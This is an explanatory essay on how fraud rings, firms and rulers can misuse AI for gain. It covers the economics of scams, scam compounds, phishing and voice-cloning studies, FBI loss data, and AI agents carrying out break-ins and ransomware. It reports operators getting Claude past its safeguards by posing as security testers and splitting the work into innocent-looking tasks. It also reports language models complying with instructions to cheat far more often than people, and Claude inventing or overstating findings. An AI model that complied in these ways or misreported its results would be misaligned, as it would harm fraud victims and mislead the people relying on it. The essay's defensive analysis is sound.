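# How a small, self-interested group could use AI against the public: fraud, extortion, surveillance, economic control and the seizure of power

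## What self-interested misuse of AI means and why AI makes it easier

Self-interested misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a small group deliberately uses an AI system for its own gain in a way that harms everyone else. The gain can be money, power, or safety from rivals and prosecutors. Such a group, called a "self-interested minority" here, can be a fraud ring, a company's management, a circle of officials, or the owners of an AI system.

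The word "deliberate" excludes accidents, such as a medical program recommending the wrong dose, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never gave it. Misuse does not require any fault in the software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes harmful human use from misalignment partly on this ground.

Restricting the definition to gain excludes terrorists who kill for a cause and loners who want people dead. People who want money or power usually hope to be alive and free to enjoy it, so the prospect of losses or penalties can deter them. The two motives can overlap, since a dictator may believe in a cause and also enjoy the luxury that comes with power. Propaganda and disinformation are a large subject of their own and fall outside the scope.

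Three kinds of actor matter here. Criminals want money they can move quickly, and they want to stay out of prison. Firms want lasting profit, which may mean higher prices, a market that no rival can enter, or rules written in their favour. Much of what a firm might do with AI is legal or untested in court. Rulers and the owners of AI systems form the third kind, because both control something many other people depend on and want to keep that control without outsiders being able to remove them. These kinds can overlap. A police chief can run an extortion racket, and a company that owns a leading AI system has some of a ruler's options as well as a firm's.

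### Where earlier catalogues put it

Researchers have catalogued harmful uses of AI for years, but the best-known catalogues don't classify them by whether the user is self-interested. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) groups them by the kind of security under attack: digital (break-ins and automated fraud), physical (drones and hijacked vehicles) and political (surveillance, persuasion and deception). It loosely defines malicious use to include all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". That definition easily covers a burglar, but it fits poorly a landlord who uses pricing software to keep rents high, because the landlord wants rent and doesn't intend to compromise anyone's security. The paper also excludes indirect harms such as mass unemployment, so it leaves out much of the economic side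 of the subject.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database maintained at MIT, classifies AI risks collected from earlier lists. The 2025 version holds 1,612 risks from 65 lists and sorts them under two schemes. The first sorts by cause: whether a human or an AI system acts, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after the system goes into use. Self-interested misuse is easy to place in this scheme because a human causes the harm intentionally, mostly after release. The second scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and self-interested misuse is spread across several of them.

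| Subdomain in the repository | Share of all risks | Share of source documents | What belongs to self-interested misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 51% | Surveillance |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 57% | Break-ins for money, private armed force |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | 40% | Nearly all of it |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | 41% | Economic control, seizure of power |
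| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% | Collusion between pricing programs |

These shares count how often writers mention a risk. They can't stand in for its likelihood, on which MIT researchers have surveyed experts separately.

The concentration of power is hard to classify. The repository lists it under socioeconomic harms rather than malicious actors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes corporations and states among the possible misusers of AI, but puts the concentration of power under "systemic" risks, which it defines as risks that no single actor intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but notes that a risk may fall into more than one category. A group that deliberately tries to control an economy poses such a risk. Its actions can look like a trend, so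 a regulator who studies only trends may miss the people responsible.

### Cheaper victims

AI helps these groups in two main ways: it lowers the cost of each victim, and it does work that once needed accomplices. The cost side comes down to a short formula. Suppose a group goes after N targets. Each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in v when it succeeds. With probability q the authorities catch the group and impose a penalty worth F. The expected profit is then

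N(pv − c) − qF

In a hypothetical example, a gang pays staff $200 to research and write to each target. One attempt in fifty succeeds and brings in $5,000, so the average attempt brings in $100, half of what it costs. If software does the same work for $1 and succeeds as often, the gang makes an average of $99 per attempt. A large enough campaign can then outweigh the risk of prison. If a campaign of any size carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty that the gang would pay $1 million to avoid, the gang still loses an average of $1,000 overall with 1,000 targets, but it gains $890,000 with 10,000.

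That overstates the gang's gain in one respect, because more victims mean more complaints, so the chance of capture, q, rises with N. But even if the larger campaign made capture 90% certain, the gang would still come out $90,000 ahead. The success rate p will change too, as banks tighten their checks and people learn to hang up. Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain most in the long run. The formula also omits victims' losses, which can far exceed what the group takes. For example, a hospital that pays a small ransom may already have cancelled a week of operations.

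*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) gives a similar formula for attacks on software: profit per exploit (a method of abusing a flaw in a program), times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. That last cost is large and mostly fixed, and it comes up front. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less. So attackers have favoured popular programs and data that almost everybody has, such as card numbers. They have mostly ignored data that matters to a particular victim, such as a financial document that person would pay a lot to protect.

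Brundage and colleagues described the same trade-off in email fraud. A message tailored to its reader works better than a generic one, but someone has to research the reader first, and a gang can't do that for a million people. The researchers expected AI to ease this trade-off, increasing both the number of attackers and the number of people worth attacking.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a study of a prototype for automated extortion, reports that one complete run cost about $0.70 in AI model fees. Assuming, for illustration, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the fees come to about $70 per success, so anyone who would pay more than that is worth attacking. The same paper gives an average payout of over $2 million by 2025, when gangs favoured high-profile targets. These fees cover only computing. A real gang must still collect and launder the ransom, and cheap computing does little to help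 with either.

The same arithmetic applies to the other actors, but v and c stand for different things. For a firm, v is the extra amount a customer pays and c is the cost of working out the most that customer will pay. For a secret police force, c is the cost of watching one person. Brundage and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system, once built, can monitor many camera feeds for much less than the wages of the analysts who would otherwise watch them.

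### Fewer accomplices

Large schemes need staff, and staff can refuse or talk. If each of k helpers independently refuses with probability r, and a single refusal stops the scheme, it survives with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. If r is 5%, a scheme with 50 helpers survives about 8% of the time, and one with 5 helpers about 77%.

AI agents might replace the other 45. An agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using software tools such as a browser or an email account. Agents have improved quickly. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By late 2026, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

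The assumption that helpers refuse independently is too simple, and dropping it changes the result a lot. Leaders recruit friends and relatives, helpers watch each other, and one scandal can turn a whole office against the leader. Suppose half of all groups are completely loyal, while in the other half each helper refuses with probability 10%. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but the 50-helper scheme now survives about 50% of the time and the 5-helper scheme about 80%, so cutting staff helps far less than it did under independence. AI should therefore matter most where a leader can't handpick everyone for loyalty, as in a ministry or an army, and less in a family crime business.

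Many schemes can survive one refusal by replacing the reluctant clerk, but they may fail if colleagues hear about it and ten more people refuse.

All of this assumes that the AI system will comply. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their main task, people watched die rolls in private and reported the results. They earned from one US cent for reporting a 1 to six cents for reporting a 6, so they could make more money by lying. Participants then wrote instructions for an agent to report on their behalf. Some agents were people, who earned a bonus for complying, and others were large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When instructed to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied 42% of the time and the language models 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for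 Human Development's summary for general readers, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second task, about hiding income from the tax authorities, the rates were 26% and 61%.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to the moral discomfort of cheating, which a person feels and a machine does not. They also found that delegating to a machine can make people less honest. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest, but only about 15% were when they could set a machine's dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial's vagueness seems to explain much of the drop, because participants who had to write instructions in plain language asked for no more cheating from machines than from people.

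Only pennies were at stake, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so 93% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for a current system asked to help with a serious crime. Of the several kinds of warning tested, the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting added to the end of the user's own instructions, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

The formula also doesn't account for the fact that copies of one model, unlike people, tend to respond alike. If one copy complies with a request, a thousand others probably will too, so adding more hardly lowers the group's odds of success. But if the model reliably refuses, the group loses the help of every copy at once. Much therefore depends on how developers build the model.

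*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, argues that the law should require AI agents to refuse illegal actions in high-stakes settings such as government. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principal and break the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. Henchmen would be harder to catch because they would obey the law when that helped them avoid attention, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. The article predicts that a market for such agents will develop unless someone prevents it.

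Fear of punishment can deter people from helping someone abuse power. A piece in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check" on officials. Courts cannot meaningfully punish software, which matters most for AI-enabled coups, where AI does the work of human supporters.

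### Open-weight models and uplift

If a group rents its AI over the internet, the company that runs it could still report the group. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, train those models to refuse harmful requests, and they can monitor what customers do and close accounts. They lose most of that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output) and run it.

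Bengio and colleagues write that once a model's weights are public, users can train its safeguards away, its maker has little means of watching what they do with it, and nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites can delete the model from their pages, which deters casual users, but a motivated group will have kept a copy or will find someone who did. On prominent tests, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, a group that can't get round a closed model's safeguards today may be able to get similar capabilities from an open-weight model within a year.

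There are still good reasons to publish weights. Poorer countries and small laboratories can build on models they could not afford to train, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, which Bengio and colleagues report is ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. This is promising for subjects such as pathogens but less so for fraud, because a model that can write a good business letter can also write a convincing fraudulent one.

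How much this matters depends on uplift, meaning how much more a group can do with AI than with the tools and people it already had. Uplift therefore varies with the group's starting point. A model that turns a novice into a competent thief may give an experienced gang of hackers only some extra speed. A ruler with a hundred thousand officials may gain almost no new powers but need the consent of far fewer people, a form of uplift that a test of technical skill would not detect.

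Measuring uplift outside the laboratory is hard. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, but they consider it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall number or severity of attacks, because a crime committed with AI might have happened without it. They also discuss marginal risk, which is the danger that a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If regulators assess marginal risk one release at a time, they may accept every release because each adds only a little to the one before, while the total risk keeps growing.

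## Fraud and impersonation

Online fraud cost Americans billions of dollars a year before chatbots existed. Much of a fraudster's daily work is writing to strangers, which language models now do well. Other parts, such as finding a bank account that will accept stolen money, have changed much less.

A long scam such as romance-baiting has five stages: finding victims, making first contact, building trust, getting paid and laundering the money. In romance-baiting, the fraudster befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. To find out how criminals organise this, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included compound managers,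 money launderers and AI specialists.

### Inside the scam compounds

Crime syndicates in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from compounds that depend on forced labour. They traffic workers or lure them with false job offers, then threaten violence against anyone who misses a quota. They also trap workers in debt by charging inflated prices for living expenses. One insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites across Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and groups of this kind were behind most of it, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a yearly count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

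In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technical systems. AI has mostly been used for making first contact and building trust.

Workers first look for victims through "wrong number" texts or dating profiles, which they set up with bought identities costing $70 to $100 each. In the first few conversations they collect the target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. Some syndicates are trying out language models to vary the opening messages, but they still need accounts that the platforms haven't blocked. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists lack of access to such channels among the main limits on automated fraud, along with unconvincing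 personas and delays in conversation.

Building trust with victims takes the most labour. Workers paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT, ask for a reply and copy it back. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT every day to draft answers, translate or polish their tone. Their managers banned Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. When a victim asks for a video call, a worker can use face-swapping software to get through a short one.

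Gressel and colleagues had heard of no scam compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the AI. The interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected falling AI prices to change that comparison. Automation would also make the syndicates harder to catch, because software can run from almost anywhere and police would have no building full of workers to raid. There would also be no survivors to describe the operation to researchers.

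People still handle the payment stage. Once a victim trusts the worker, senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fake trading site, which a syndicate can buy for a little over $200. The site displays invented profits, and the staff often let the victim withdraw a small real sum. The victim then deposits larger sums and faces demands for fees when trying to withdraw them. Insiders said the syndicates keep this stage for their most skilled people, because one mistake can waste weeks of work.

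AI can write instructions for laundering money, but a gang still has to find someone with a working bank account who will follow them. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received payment instructions that seemed to come from the title company, and wired over $1.3 million to an account chosen by a fraudster. The account holder was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

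### Who becomes worth defrauding

Leaving aside the risk of punishment, a fraudster breaks even when the success rate equals the cost per target divided by the takings from a successful scam. If a successful scam brings in $1,000 and each target costs $5, the break-even rate is 0.5%, or one victim in 200 targets. At 5 cents per target, it is 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

The people newly at risk are mostly those scammers now give up on. Workers in scam compounds drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because weeks of conversation would probably earn nothing. Software can continue those conversations for pennies. If the success rate stays at 0.5%, the smallest theft worth attempting falls from $1,000 to $10. People who speak languages few scammers know also lose some protection.

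Five cents covers only the conversation. For each victim who pays, the scammer also has to spend money on closing the deal and laundering the proceeds. If that costs $200, a $1,000 theft nets $800 and the break-even rate rises only slightly, to 0.00625%. But someone with only $150 to lose isn't worth defrauding at any success rate. Scammers who need a skilled person to close the deal will therefore probably keep targeting savings and pensions. Small thefts will probably spread where software can also collect the money, for example through card details typed into a fake delivery page.

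### Experiments on phishing, voices and trust

A phishing message poses as something trustworthy to get the reader to click a link or give away a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could do the tailoring. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

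The first group received an adapted piece of ordinary spam, and 12% clicked the link. Human experts wrote the second group's email, which offered a research collaboration, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personalized email, and 54% clicked. The same tool wrote the fourth group's emails, with a person correcting its work where needed, and 56% clicked. A journal version appeared in June 2026 with the same results.

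Each group had about 25 people, so the tie between AI and the experts is imprecise. Each of the two 54% figures has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and the true rates could easily be 20 points apart. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, while the AI wrote to each person separately. However, the gap between either of them and ordinary spam is too large to be due to chance.

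Messages produced by hand and by the AI tool differed far more in cost than in how often people clicked. The researchers spent about 34 minutes researching and writing to one person by hand, while the AI tool did it for about four cents. The tool's profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

Heiding and colleagues used these results to estimate profits. They assumed that a successful theft brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, so an email written by an expert or an AI earns about $1.70 on average. An expert who writes two emails an hour makes under $4 an hour, far less than an ordinary American wage. They assumed that each AI email takes one minute of human time, which works out to about $100 an hour before wages and about $66 after.

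The weakest part of the estimate is the 2.35% figure, which the researchers borrowed from legitimate marketing because they had no credible figure for crime. At 0.6%, the bottom of their range, even the AI scheme earns an American fraudster less than a normal job would, though it is still profitable at Russian wages. The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

In a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) started from email addresses alone, gathered personal information about the owners and tested AI-written spear phishing on 7,700 people. The security company Phishing Tackle reports that personalised messages nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones, at about three cents each. That is a smaller gain than the jump from 12% to 54% in the 2024 trial, but the larger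 sample gives it more weight. It is still enough to make personalisation profitable for a criminal. If thefts rise in line with clicks and each one brings in $1,000, the three cents pays for itself as long as generic emails work more than once in about 67,000 attempts.

Personal details in phishing emails seem to work by lowering suspicion. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers rated 35 AI-written emails. Seven of the ten they found most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten they found least suspicious. The readers knew they were judging emails, which is easier than spotting a phishing email in a busy inbox.

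*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked a link. The emails came from templates, without research on each recipient, and the volunteers knew they had joined a study about email. The result shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people, but not whether it fools them more often than human-written phishing, because nobody received a human-written email for comparison.

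Telephone fraud used to require a person with a convincing voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short clips from the openings of scam calls, half recorded by people and half generated by AI. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The clips used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the low score may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general. The synthetic voices were also generic, whereas a cloned voice imitates someone the victim knows. A grandmother might notice a flaw in a clone of her grandson's voice, or she might be too frightened to listen for one.

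Romance-baiting scams depend on trust built over weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested a seven-day version, in which participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each, believing that both were people. One was a language model agent, built to send short messages, make typing errors and wait before replying. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

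Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) did what the AI asked and 18% (about four) did what the human asked. Participants gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. When the AI forgot one participant's name, the participant accepted its apology for being forgetful.

The human partners in that comparison were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work. A scammer with months of practice and a quota to meet might do better, as the researchers acknowledge. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The trial does show that a 2025 model could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect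 it, which is much of the work that scam compounds now force people to do.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that the signs were noticeable but people needed a reason to look for them, in which case a warning at the right moment could help.

### What victims report

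In 2025, the FBI for the first time counted complaints that mention AI. These made up 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received (about 2%) and $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses (about 4%).

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | AI share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
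| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Impersonating the government | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, sometimes following the email with a call in a cloned voice. The figure for romance scams includes "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams. In the employment cases, some applicants used faked voices in online interviews, and interviewers noticed that the lips on screen didn't match the sound. The FBI thinks those applicants mainly wanted access to company networks. Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the losses reported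 in complaints that mention AI. Fraudsters there use AI to run thousands of differently worded conversations and to make videos of celebrities or executives endorsing the scheme.

The 4% figure is probably too low. According to *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, an article on the advertising trade site PPC Land, analysts tagged a complaint as AI-linked only when the person filing it mentioned AI. Someone who spent two months texting an invented fiancée has no way of knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the texts. The FBI also notes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. Some victims must also wrongly blame AI for calls that people made, since Bhatti's listeners often mistook human voices for synthetic ones. Even when a complaint is correctly tagged, the fraud might have succeeded without AI.

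Complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $40,000, against $21,000 for all complaints, and roughly two-thirds of that gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment victims lose about $118,500 on average, and investment fraud makes up about a fifth of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of complaints overall. If each complaint mentioning AI had involved the usual loss for its type, investment or other, the average would still have been about $33,600. The two-thirds figure is approximate because the FBI sorts only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI by type.

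Many victims never report the crime. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that online scams and crimes, including unreported ones, cost $148.2 billion, or about $1,000 per American household. The federation multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 because about 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 national survey had reported the crime to law enforcement. The same multiplier raises the $893 million figure for AI to $6.3 billion.

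This assumes that people who stay silent lose as much on average as people who complain, which seems unlikely, because someone who has lost $50 has less reason to complain than someone who has lost a house. The total is about $85 billion if silent victims lose half as much, and about $34 billion if they lose a tenth as much. The federation calls its multiplier conservative and points to studies with reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would imply a multiplier of 20 or more. It is also suing Meta over scam advertisements, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. For AI fraud, the multiplier at best corrects for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

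### Where fraud breaks

A more convincing message doesn't help a fraudster if the payment fails, so the later stages of a fraud are a natural place to intervene. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute that took part in the 7,700-person trial, likewise advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and to limit what an intruder can do next.

Delaying a payment gives the victim time to notice and the bank time to act. When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2025 it did this in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, two home buyers had wired more than $449,000 to an impostor, and the whole sum was still in the account. But the 58% covers only cases that met the FBI's reporting criteria, and the frozen money equals only about 3% of all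 reported losses. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which a bank can't recall. This is the best evidence for delaying payments, but it is indirect. It supports the reasoning behind delays but doesn't compare delayed payments with instant ones, so it can't show how much money delays would save.

A call-back check means confirming a payment request through a phone number that the payer already had, rather than one supplied in the message. It works against a cloned voice because nobody has to tell whether the voice is fake. Banks made a similar check a month after the Missouri case, when a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, alerted by the earlier freeze, contacted the sending bank to confirm the instructions, which proved fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money. This is only one success, and it depended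 on an earlier victim having complained. The check also does little against romance-baiting, where the victim intends to pay and would confirm the transfer if the bank called.

Making banks liable for losses would give them a reason to hold suspicious payments. At present, a bank that lets a fraudulent transfer through may lose nothing, while one that blocks a genuine transfer annoys a customer. Liability would also lead to more delays for honest customers and some false claims. Banks can stop some of these payments. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked a link in Heiding and Lermen's trial said he had nearly lost money to a real scam shortly before, but his bank had declined the transaction. His account doesn't show whether liability would make banks do this more often.

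Platforms can close the accounts scammers use to reach victims. PPC Land reports that Google suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024, and that reports of scam advertisements using AI deepfakes fell by 90% after it changed its rules on celebrity impersonation. That drop was on one company's service, and the advertisers may have gone elsewhere. Across social media as a whole, reported scam losses grew eightfold between 2020 and 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures quoted by the Consumer Federation of America. The FTC is the American consumer protection agency. Platforms also have a financial reason to act slowly. According to PPC Land, Reuters obtained internal projections in which Meta estimated that scam advertising brought in up to 10% of its 2024 revenue.

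AI companies can also close accounts, if they can recognise a scam. Gressel and colleagues ran filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google on 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. Meta's filter had caught 98% of tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money, but the trust-building part of romance-baiting looks like friendly conversation. The researchers suggest looking at how a conversation develops over days, since rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments is a pattern that no single message reveals. That would mean monitoring many private conversations between people in genuine relationships.

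The FBI has tried directly warning victims who still trust the scammer. Under Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, agents look for people caught in cryptocurrency investment scams and contact them. In 2025 they reached 3,780 people, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. One was about to cash out $750,000 from a retirement account. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved $226 million that year, or about $60,000 per person, though the figure depends on how much more those people would have sent without a warning.

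## Computer break-ins, extortion and blackmail

Criminals who break into a company's computers can make money in several ways. They can steal money, card numbers or passwords. They can run ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files so that they can't be read without a key, and then sell the victim the key. They can also copy private files and threaten to publish them unless the victim pays. Many gangs both encrypt and copy files, so that a victim with good backups still has a reason to pay.

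Computer break-ins, extortion and blackmail take much the same work. Someone has to find a way in, reach the machines that matter, pick out the valuable data, set a price and collect. Criminals can buy the way in. Sellers on dark web markets offered access to a victim for about $671 on average in 2025, according to figures from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, reported by the SANS Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) puts that year's median ransom payment at $59,556. A gang therefore recovers the price of access if about one purchase in 89 leads to a payment of that size. The other steps used to require skilled people, but AI agents now do much of that work.

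### What agents have done in real attacks

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen files. It then analysed each victim's finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote the ransom note. The criminal threatened to publish the files rather than encrypting them.

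The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts but did not say how many victims paid, so the case is better evidence of how much one person could attempt than of how much they could earn.

A campaign that Anthropic detected a month later needed even less human work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that wanted secrets rather than money, so it is relevant here only for how much of the work was automated. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, an agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building a way to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

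The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they split the job into small tasks that each looked innocent. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as new discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. An extortionist would have to check them too, because a victim could easily ignore a threat to publish files that don't exist.

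Later cases were about money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

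The affiliates also stole their victims' keys to AI services and used them to run their own agents, so a victim could be paying for attacks on other companies. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted.

A Russian-speaking criminal in the same set of cases took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The same person then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying but failing to reach an unreleased Claude model.

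People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. As with fraud, Anthropic expects the lower costs to make poorer targets worth attacking. The cases can't show how common this is, since Anthropic sees only its own customers' activity and published its most notable findings.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it considers the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the agent entered through a known flaw, reached a second server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When one of its logins failed, it found the cause and issued a working fix 31 seconds later. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer.

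The extortion was badly botched. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom could not have brought the records back. The Bitcoin address in the note is also a standard example from programming documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. Or the operator may own the address, which has received about 46 bitcoin over the years.

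It's also unclear how independent the agent was. Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions, and the agent logged in to the second server with an administrator's password of unknown origin, which a person may have supplied. Expel responded calmly in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). The victim still lost the data, so careless automation can do a lot of damage even when nobody profits from it.

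A mixture of human and automated work may be more typical. The security company Bitdefender investigated a ransomware attack on European schools in which a person carried out some parts by hand and an AI agent ran others. It was the first such attack the company had investigated, according to Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026).

Victims report far more AI use. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reports that 84% of surveyed victims said attackers had used AI. Semperis, which sells security products, got the figure by polling 1,200 IT and security professionals. Victims see the ransom note and the damage but rarely the attacker's tools, so many of these answers must be guesses.

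### Finding flaws and repairing them

Many break-ins exploit a flaw in a program, and the strongest models are now very good at finding flaws. Anthropic says that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which it restricted access, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. The count doesn't show how many an attacker could use in practice.

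Attackers have found new flaws with less capable models. Anthropic identified a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who kept agents searching around the clock for weaknesses in network and security equipment. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. Neither the group nor the activist was after money, but an extortionist could use the same methods.

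Defenders can run the same search, and they have a large advantage because a program's maintainer only has to fix a flaw once to protect every user who installs the update. An attacker who was saving that flaw for later can no longer use it against those users.

The advantage disappears when people don't install the update. The agent in Sysdig's case attacked its main target through a flaw known since 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020. Clark expects agents to make it almost free to try every old flaw on neglected machines.

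Even careful organisations leave gaps in their security. Suppose a company has 200 machines connected to the internet, and each independently has a 1% chance of missing an important update. The chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Cutting the chance per machine to 0.1% lowers this to about 18%. In practice, missed updates tend to cluster, because an office that neglects one machine usually neglects others, so some companies will have no exposed machines and others will have dozens.

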